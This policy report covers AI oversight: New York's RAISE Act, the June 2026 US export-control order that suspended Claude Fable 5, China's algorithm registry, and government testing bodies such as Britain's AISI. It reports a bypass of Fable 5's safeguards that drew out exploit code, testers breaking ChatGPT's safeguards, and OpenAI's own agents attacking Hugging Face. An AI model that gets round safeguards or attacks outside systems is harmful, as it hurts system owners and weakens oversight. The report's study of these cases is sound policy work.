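New York's courts have stopped agencies from stretching broad powers before. In 1987, the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council adopted, even though a statute let the council deal with any matter affecting public health. One reason was that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on smoking restrictions. In 2014, the court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks on similar grounds.

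This creates a risk for supporters of RAISE Act 2.0. If the bill fails, a developer could cite the failure in challenging any DIGIT rule that resembles part of it, including a rule on reports about automated research. DIGIT would have a stronger case than the health council, because its statute specifically mentions more reporting. It might still be wise to propose the reporting rule before the legislature votes on the bill.

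### The export controls of June 2026

Officials sometimes find stronger powers in laws that have nothing to do with disclosure. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models. Developers could provide this access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

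Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model shortly afterwards, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

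Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a rule needs (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department's export-control bureau, BIS, had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. BIS also didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

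The letter didn't formally breach the executive order, because the order's disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models and another section leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But the letter made the framework look much less voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

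*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. Larkfield, from the earlier example, can't tell whether it still decides when to release its next model.

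The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything by answering. The House had passed its bill on remote access in January because export controls didn't seem to cover remote use. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

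### What the government knew when it acted

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that government monitoring had not detected. It got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government did have knowledge of its own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, does such assessments.

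It isn't clear how much this knowledge shaped the decision. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter, described a warning that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and David Sacks called the bypass far more serious, saying it could make a cyberweapon work.

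Monitoring should be able to settle this dispute. If CAISI ran a standard set of tests on every leading model, officials might be able to check within a day whether a reported bypass gave attackers anything new. The administration had discarded part of this groundwork in January 2025 when, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, it scrapped Biden's plan for Commerce to collect companies' test results.

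Earlier testing seems to have been more useful for ending the controls. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were extremely strong. Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Officials who had never tested a frontier model's safeguards would probably have needed longer.

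The episode is strong evidence that legal authority saves time. Commerce stopped two models three days after their release, while a government with full groundwork in the earlier calculation needed 10 to 13 months to bring a rule into force. The comparison is a little unfair, since an order to one company requires much less drafting than a rule for an industry. The episode is weaker evidence that visibility leads to good decisions, because nobody outside the government can see how officials weighed what they knew.

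### Objections to giving officials these powers

Courts may strike down a power that officials have stretched too far. The US Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights are public.

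These rulings mostly threaten old statutes that officials apply to new problems, as Commerce did in June. A statute that let an agency set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, based on published tests, would be much easier to defend. Such narrow criteria would keep the agency from responding to a danger that has little to do with training compute, but they are still better than a broad power that courts strike down.

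Delegation also weakens democratic consent. Legislators who voted for a light reporting duty on a few companies may find that officials have extended it to fifty. Even before the Fable 5 letter, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Secrecy makes this worse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model just before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

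In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's delegated powers at any time, or block individual changes made under them. The powers last five years, until 2029, but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

Congress can't simply copy the EU's veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to overturn an agency's decision. That usually requires the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Center for American Progress suggests congressional overrides along with mandatory disclosure and access to courts, but an override would rarely work against a president who supported the restriction.

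An automatic expiry date might work better. A statute could let an agency restrict a model for 60 days, after which the restriction would end unless Congress extended it. Officials could still act overnight in an emergency. The June controls lasted 18 days, so this limit wouldn't have affected them. The statute would have to stop the agency from reissuing the same order on day 61.

Uncertainty for companies is the most practical objection. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown warned that actions against individual companies create uncertainty for the cloud and AI industry. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without notice. In *The Fable Fiasco*, R Street asks whether the government can now shut down a model whenever someone reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so such a power would need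 a standard for how serious the flaw must be. Anthropic and several other companies have started drafting one, which scores a bypass partly on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. Officials could use such a score, but they should be wary of letting developers alone decide what counts as serious.

Changing a threshold is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model. A legislature can reduce the remaining uncertainty by requiring several months' notice. It could also apply the new threshold only to training runs that start after a certain date, but this would exempt existing models, including the ones that prompted the change. Fixed statutes don't guarantee certainty either, since they can be rewritten quickly, as the RAISE Act was.

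Officials can also use many of these powers to loosen a law. The Commission could raise its threshold to 10^26 by the same procedure it would use to lower it, and the developers this would exempt have an incentive to ask for the change. New York's rulemaking clause carries less of this risk because DIGIT can add reporting duties but can't repeal the ones in the statute. DIGIT could still decide that no additional duties are needed.

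## China's algorithm registry and the rules built on it

New York's DIGIT office can probably ask developers for more information than the RAISE Act requires. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has been expanding its demands on companies since 2022. It first had companies fill out a short form to register the software that recommends news and videos. A year and a half later, it was testing chatbots before companies could release them. Supporters of monitoring can cite the register as a basis for later rules. But the CAC was already a powerful censor in 2022, and it might have written the same rules without a register.

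### What companies file

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. They cover algorithms that generate, personalize or rank content, filter search results, or assign work such as food deliveries. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file with the registry, and the provisions define neither phrase.

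A company has to file within 10 working days of starting the service, so it doesn't need permission to launch. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field it serves and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app. If the filed information changes, the company has 10 working days to update it. The fine for not filing is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000).

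Companies must provide more information on the filing form than the provisions mention. Sheehan and Du (2022) worked this out in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* from screenshots in the filing website's user manual. A company must name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the sources, and say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It must also upload a report on the algorithm's security. The manual mentions further sections on strategy and risks but doesn't show them. Sheehan and Du concluded that companies probably weren't handing over their code, though some observers had assumed they were.

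The CAC makes very little of this public. The first 30 public entries appeared in August 2022 and included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media company, explained that it compiles its list of trending searches by adding up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

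Officials may not have understood the confidential part much better. At one meeting, ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was a reasonable start, because it would show officials where they lacked information and provide "scaffolding" for further demands. They noted that China's early internet controls had also looked clumsy until officials learned enough to tighten them. They made this prediction in December 2022, before most of the later rules existed.

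### The rules that followed

New rules in January 2023 covered "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the rules required companies to file under the 2022 provisions, through the same website, where one menu category covers both sets of rules. They also extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology to others, so the CAC received filings from model developers as well as app owners. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own chatbot and once for the version it sells to businesses.

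Regulators were originally worried about deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that the term "deep synthesis" came from a 2020 report by Tencent's policy institute, which argued that "deepfake" stigmatized a useful technology. Regulators adopted the milder term and a much broader definition that included text. They signed the rules on November 25, 2022, so on paper China had already regulated ChatGPT when OpenAI released it five days later.

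The CAC still decided that it needed specific rules for generative AI. It published a draft in April 2023, and the final interim measures took effect that August. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 provisions. Officials also set up a second, much harder procedure, in which they test a model before its release.

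Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan thinks regulators were running something closer to a licensing system, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that the original filing was still largely a formality. For public chatbots, however, officials got access before launch and could block a release, which is licensing in practice.

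The labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require companies to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and with hidden ones in the file's metadata. Companies must submit material about their labels when they go through algorithm filing or a security assessment, so the filing is now also used to check labelling. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels.

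In July 2026 the CAC and four other agencies brought in rules on human-like AI, services that imitate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article. Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the CAC's provincial office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. They may also need to update their existing algorithm filing. They can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and after every two hours of continuous use they must remind users how long they have been talking.

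The 2026 rules exclude work assistants, customer service and study aids that involve no lasting emotional interaction. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, questions whether regulating by type of service can work when people also become emotionally dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is a good objection, but the older rules weaken it a little because a general chatbot open to the Chinese public should already be on file, so officials know which company to contact if its users start treating it as a companion.

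China introduced measures on AI ethics and AI agents at about the same time. Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on both.

| Rules on | From public draft to force | What they reused | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 to March 2022 (6 months) | The test of influence on public opinion, from a 2018 document | Filing website and form |
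| Deep synthesis | January 2022 to January 2023 (11 months) | Website, form, regulator and legal test | Filing by suppliers of the technology |
| Generative AI | April to August 2023 (4 months) | All of the above, plus a list of firms already on file | Tests before release |
| Labelling | September 2024 to September 2025 (almost 12 months) | Filing and assessment, as a check on labels | Hidden labels that platforms must look for |
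| Human-like AI | December 2025 to July 2026 (6.5 months) | Filing, assessments and provincial offices | User thresholds, yearly reviews, limits for minors |

By August 2024, 190 generative AI models had completed the harder procedure. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026), and 1,245 by October 31, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which only call a model already on file, had registered separately with local offices.

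Companies completed 133 of the filings in September and October 2026. Only one was for a human-like service, although the rules on such services had been in force since July. This may be because few companies launched new ones, or because most companion apps had already filed as ordinary chatbots, but the totals don't show which.

### One chatbot from filing to launch

Suppose Meridai, the invented company that publishes its models' weights, is based in Shanghai and wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot. It first submits the ordinary algorithm filing on the CAC's website, choosing the category for generated content, listing its training data and uploading a self-assessment. If it also sells the model to other businesses, it files again as a technology supplier.

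Because the chatbot is open to the public, Meridai must also go through the harder procedure. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company applies or waits for officials to ask. Either way, it prepares at least five attachments: a security self-assessment, its agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

Before submitting these, Meridai tests the chatbot itself. Sheehan describes a draft standard from October 2023 that gives an idea of what the tests involve. It required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable, and that more than 90% of the model's answers to sensitive questions, on subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender, be acceptable. The draft also limited refusals, so Meridai couldn't pass by making the chatbot refuse everything.

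Meridai then creates test accounts for the provincial office, which may do its own testing or only forward documents to the central CAC. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the tests. If officials dislike the answers, Meridai retrains the model and resubmits it. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and resubmit. Repeated resubmissions can take a long time, though, and the government publishes only the successes.

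Once officials are satisfied, Meridai gets its number and can launch. It has to display the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page. App stores also ask about compliance. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers of generative AI apps for mainland China can submit declarations, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

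The CAC appears to stay in touch with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. Meridai needs a new safety assessment before giving its chatbot a personality that acts as a friend. A legal publisher like Pagewell that builds a research tool by calling Meridai's model over the internet needs only the local registration.

### Whether the registry made later rules faster

The generative AI rules are the best evidence that the registry sped up later regulation. They took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The deep synthesis rules took effect nearly four years after a face-swap video made deepfakes notorious in China in February 2019. State media were attacking recommendation algorithms by 2017, more than four years before the provisions on them took effect. Article 17 of the generative AI rules could deal with registration in a single sentence because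 the website, the form and the legal test already existed.

The registry was only one of several differences. ChatGPT also alarmed officials far more than a face-swap video had, and the pandemic had delayed the earlier work in 2020.

The dates are evidence against a larger role for the registry. The CAC published its draft on deep synthesis on January 28, 2022, but the filing website opened on March 1, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws. The draft therefore could not have drawn on the registry's filings. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilization also predates the registry, since the CAC had used it in a 2018 document on security assessments.

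Rulemaking hasn't become faster either. The 2022 provisions took 186 days to go from public draft to taking effect, when there was no registry to build on. The rules on human-like AI took 200 days, even though the registry held more than a thousand filings by then. These figures leave out any time officials saved before publishing a draft, but they don't suggest that a fuller registry shortens the public part of the process.

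The CAC could also move quickly before 2022. Its Beijing branch summoned the managers of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, in December 2017, and a few months later the CAC made app stores block new downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. After a face-swapping app called Zao went viral in August 2019, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on fake video by November. Sheehan calls those rules vague and probably slapdash, as Whittlestone and Clark would expect from a government that regulates a technology before studying it.

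The CAC's work between 2019 and 2022 fits their argument better than the registry does. In early 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted technical requirements and asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. The CAC may also consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. This work is a likely reason the later rules were more detailed than those of 2019. But the CAC learned from voluntary meetings, before any company had to file.

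Press coverage prompted some of the rules. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights, and advisers told Sheehan that the public outcry led to the worker protections in the 2022 provisions. The registry did help the public see the response. According to Meituan's entry, its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest.

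Different bureaus of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) seem to have led the drafting of different rules. Sheehan infers from the addresses for public comments that the bureau for internet law wrote the first two sets of rules, while the one for cybersecurity coordination wrote the draft on generative AI. Comments on human-like AI went to a third bureau, for network management technology, according to the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). This suggests that officials did not learn a lot from the filings, since otherwise one would expect the CAC to have kept using the people who handled them. The evidence is weak, though, because the bureaus may share what they know.

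A strong regulator probably explains most of the speed. In the earlier calculation of regulatory lag, the longest step was getting legal authority, and the CAC had little need to wait for that even in 2019. The registry could save time only on finding the covered companies and preparing to enforce a rule, and it probably did save some. It also gave officials a point at which they could stop a product, and they turned that into a licensing step without waiting for a law that established one. Sheehan and Du's prediction about scaffolding was right in that sense.

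The American state laws should eventually provide a better test of whether a register speeds up later rules, because New York has a register but a much weaker regulator than China. If new rules also come quickly there, that will be stronger evidence that the register helps.

### What the registry was built to see

The CAC's central mission is to control what people read and say online, and the registry reflects this. In a 2016 interview, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's newspaper replied that algorithms made editors even more necessary. Sheehan traces the 2022 provisions to this dispute. The provisions, which don't use the term "artificial intelligence", require companies to spread "positive energy" and to keep their lists of popular topics in line with "mainstream value orientations".

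This purpose also determines who files. The first batch of registrations included an app that recommends parenting tips. A company that trained the most capable model in China but used it only for its own research would apparently not have to file, because the model would have no public audience.

The known parts of the form include no questions about how much computing power a company used for training, where its chips are, or how well its model can hack. In the CAC's total of 1,245, a simple phone assistant counts the same as a frontier model. The total is good evidence that generative AI has spread quickly in China, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any Chinese model could break into a network like Zero Energy.

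The CAC could add a hacking test more easily than most governments could, because it already gets access to public chatbots before release, whereas Britain's AISI has to rely on developers' consent. The change might require little more than a new technical standard. This is the strongest case for the registry as a foundation for later regulation, though the testers would need very different skills from the ones they use to judge answers about politics, and they would still miss models that never reach the public.

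### What other countries could copy

Much of the registry's design would work in a country with independent courts. The form is short, and the company sends a public summary along with a confidential filing. A number on the product lets anyone check that the company has filed. Officials have a deadline to respond. An application built on somebody else's model gets a lighter procedure, which would settle how New York should treat Pagewell. Later laws can refer to the same filing instead of requiring another one.

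The fines alone wouldn't make companies comply, since even $15,000 is trivial for a company like ByteDance. The stronger reason to file is that the CAC can have a company's apps removed. A country that copied the form and the fines without that power might find that few companies come forward, as New York City did with its law on hiring tools.

The power to withhold a filing number wouldn't transfer as easily to the United States. The 2022 provisions require officials to accept a filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete, and they don't list approval of the chatbot's answers as a condition. An American court would probably order the agency to accept the form, much as New York's courts have stopped agencies from exceeding the powers their statutes give them. It would also reject tests of political opinions on free speech grounds, and it might find "social mobilization capabilities"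 too vague to enforce. In China the courts answer to the same party as the regulator, so a company has little hope of winning such a case.

This flexibility creates uncertainty for Chinese companies. Bit Wise heard that the procedure could differ from one company to the next and change within three months. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A legislature elsewhere could require approval for models with dangerous abilities, but it would have to say so in the statute, publish the tests and let developers appeal. Officials there would find it harder to tighten the requirement than the CAC did.

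They would also have to test far fewer products. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the harder procedure for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's director promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' costs. The CAC had accepted fewer than 200 models by then, and it now accepts more than that every four months.

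## Trained officials and working relations with developers

The Chinese regulator had legal power over ByteDance but too few people who understood its software, so the company's staff had to explain their algorithms to officials with metaphors. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments that did their own monitoring to end up with people who could analyze advanced technology, advise other departments, and build better technical relationships with industry and academia. These people may be more useful than the measurements, because test results can be out of date within months and the officials who ran the tests can design new ones.

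### What experienced officials can do faster

Trained officials save time mainly when a government drafts a rule and starts to enforce it. Officials who have run hacking tests know that ten attempts are too few to support a legal threshold, while those without that experience may learn this only when a company challenges the rule in court. Hiring specialists after a law passes is also slow, because the companies it covers want to hire the same people.

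Contacts at developers help officials most in the first days of an emergency. New York's register will give officials a name at each large developer, but the person named may be a lawyer who has never spoken to them. In July, OpenAI took five days to announce that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An official who knew the security chiefs at the leading companies could have asked all of them on the first day to check their logs.

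Trust affects what a company will hand over without a legal order. OpenAI let Britain's AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which a cautious lawyer might have advised against. In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers broke the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The testers report such problems to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it did. A law requiring companies to submit their models couldn't easily make engineers be frank about the models' weaknesses.

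Institutional memory is whatever remains after people leave. If a share *r* of the staff leaves each year, then:

share of the original staff left after *t* years = (1 − *r*)^*t*

An office that loses 30% of its staff a year keeps only about a third of its original staff after three years, while one that loses 15% a year keeps about three-fifths. Many of AISI's staff turned down far better pay at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for decades. Good records and shared tools reduce the harm from turnover. AISI runs its tests with Inspect, free software that it wrote, so a newcomer can rerun an old test without finding the person who designed it. Several other national institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect.

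### What four governments have built

| Body | People | Money | Power to compel | Agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 100 in May 2026 | About $80 million a year | None | Voluntary testing before release; research memorandum with Google DeepMind |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No permanent director | $10 million a year | None | Voluntary testing agreements with leading developers |
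| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned in 2024 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand documents and access to models | A voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act |
| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Charges on large developers | Can demand reports, but not models | None; registration is compulsory |

AISI has the most testing experience of the four. DSIT, its parent department in the British government, says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The New York Times puts AISI's government funding at £360 million (about $480 million), which must cover several years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American center's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget.

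The American center also had a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brought its funds to about $15 million in 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $10 million would pay for 28 people with nothing left for computing. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, which is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal center, but IFP estimates that doing everything the administration has asked of the center would cost $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in statute, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

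The center's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A developer that had built a working relationship with the center's director would have had to start again at least twice this year. The administration also renamed the center, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

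The center's agreements with developers have been more stable than its leadership. It signed the first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and it renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements provide for joint research and testing before release.

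The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four but could not use them until August. Many of its staff also work on other matters, such as promoting European AI.

New York's office is the newest. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director, on September 21, a little over three months before the RAISE Act's duties begin. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identifies him as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. That background suits an office that will mostly receive and check documents, but the office will also need somebody who can tell whether a developer's risk assessment makes technical sense. The attorney general's new enforcement unit, which was still hiring in mid-November, will develop policy proposals as well as bring cases,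 according to EconoTimes. Its lawyers could therefore use what they learn from enforcement to draft new rules.

### When Britain got early access, and when it didn't

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. An institute that first had to recruit testers, negotiate terms and build a simulated network could not have done this in six days.

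The American response was less orderly, according to IFP. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget for CAISI, so it had reason to stress the confusion, but the comparison is still good evidence that relationships help a government *learn* sooner.

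Some evidence suggests that trained officials and working relations with developers also help a government to act. On November 29, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and set out four principles, including rapid incident reporting and independent checks on developers. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits both the institute and his own recent conversations with the leading labs. A warning from technical staff thus became government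 policy in a day, although principles for an international discussion are far easier to announce than a rule that binds companies.

Two months earlier, the same institute's access had proved fragile. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

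The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the first report and the return of access. That is a long interruption when testing a model. Under the American framework's 30-day limit, for example, testers who lost 17 days would lose more than half of their head start. AISI had no legal powers, so it could do little about the interruption.

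AISI's access is narrow even when its relations with developers are good. Its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. They can therefore find out that a model is good at hacking, but they can't easily judge whether AI is taking over the work of building the next model, which was one of the main worries in the directors' letter.

### How officials can end up serving the companies they watch

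Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. A testing institute that depends on voluntary access is under pressure to avoid harsh reports, because a developer could respond by providing its next model late or not at all. METR acknowledged this pressure in its work with Anthropic, and a government body without legal powers faces it too.

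AISI's record is some evidence against capture. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers have kept sending it models. But it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether its public reports are milder than its private ones.

The prospect of a job at a developer puts a second pressure on officials. Outside its senior leadership, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, while AI companies have offered some of its staff packages worth millions. An official who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason to be lenient with it now, and may do so without noticing. This worry is weaker for testers than for people who write rules or decide on penalties. Developers want to hire people who can break their models, so finding an embarrassing flaw may improve a tester's job prospects.

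The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on California's law suggests how small this field is. Of its 13 writers and five advisers, one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and one adviser, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that either slanted it. Neither was an official at the time. But Cuéllar had helped lead the California Report that the governor requested, and Ball had worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, so each company now employs someone who recently advised a government on how to regulate it.

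People also move into government. Michael Chen, another of the report's writers, went from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office's reading of the law in the Hugging Face case was disputed, so it could benefit from someone who has spent months studying the law's purpose. AISI recruited from OpenAI and Google. A government that refused to hire from industry would avoid some conflicts of interest, but would have far fewer people who knew how a frontier model is built.

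Money can also compromise an evaluator, as Whittlestone and Clark warned. In October, Britain announced a new biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is more than three times AISI's yearly budget. A voluntary contributor can at least threaten not to renew its funding. Developers also fund DIGIT, but New York's statute requires them to pay, so a company can't punish the office by withdrawing its share.

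In the United States, critics worry about the White House at least as much as about the companies. CAISI's officials now report informally to the White House, and the center has stopped publishing its research, which prompted questions from Congress in August. Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center influence and money. A White House official attributed the new reporting arrangement to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

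The center's mandate is also awkward. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main contact in government and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An office with that job may build excellent relations with developers, but it is less likely to tell a foreign regulator that an American model needs restricting.

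### Protecting their independence

Legal power to demand access would remove the most direct pressure. The EU has this power, but Britain would need new legislation. A British law might not have helped much in September, because companies would have faced a legal demand from London and a contrary request from Washington, and they could have satisfied both by launching later in Britain. Legal power is also more useful for obtaining a model than for getting engineers to help with it, so a government would still want good relations with them.

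Better pay would keep more people, and governments can afford it. Giving each of AISI's roughly 100 employees another £100,000 a year would cost about £10 million before taxes and pensions, or about a sixth of its budget. This wouldn't match the best offers from industry, but it might persuade someone to stay for four years instead of two. IFP recommends that CAISI use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal scale allows.

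Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, but they can take jobs with companies the agency oversees. A stricter rule could stop DIGIT's staff from joining any large frontier developer for a year. Because there are so few of these companies, the rule would close off many of the best jobs in the field, and some good candidates would never apply. The state could pay people during the gap, or limit the ban to staff who decide on rules and penalties. Conflicts of interest that officials bring with them are easier to handle. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who now chairs AISI, sold his stake after joining.

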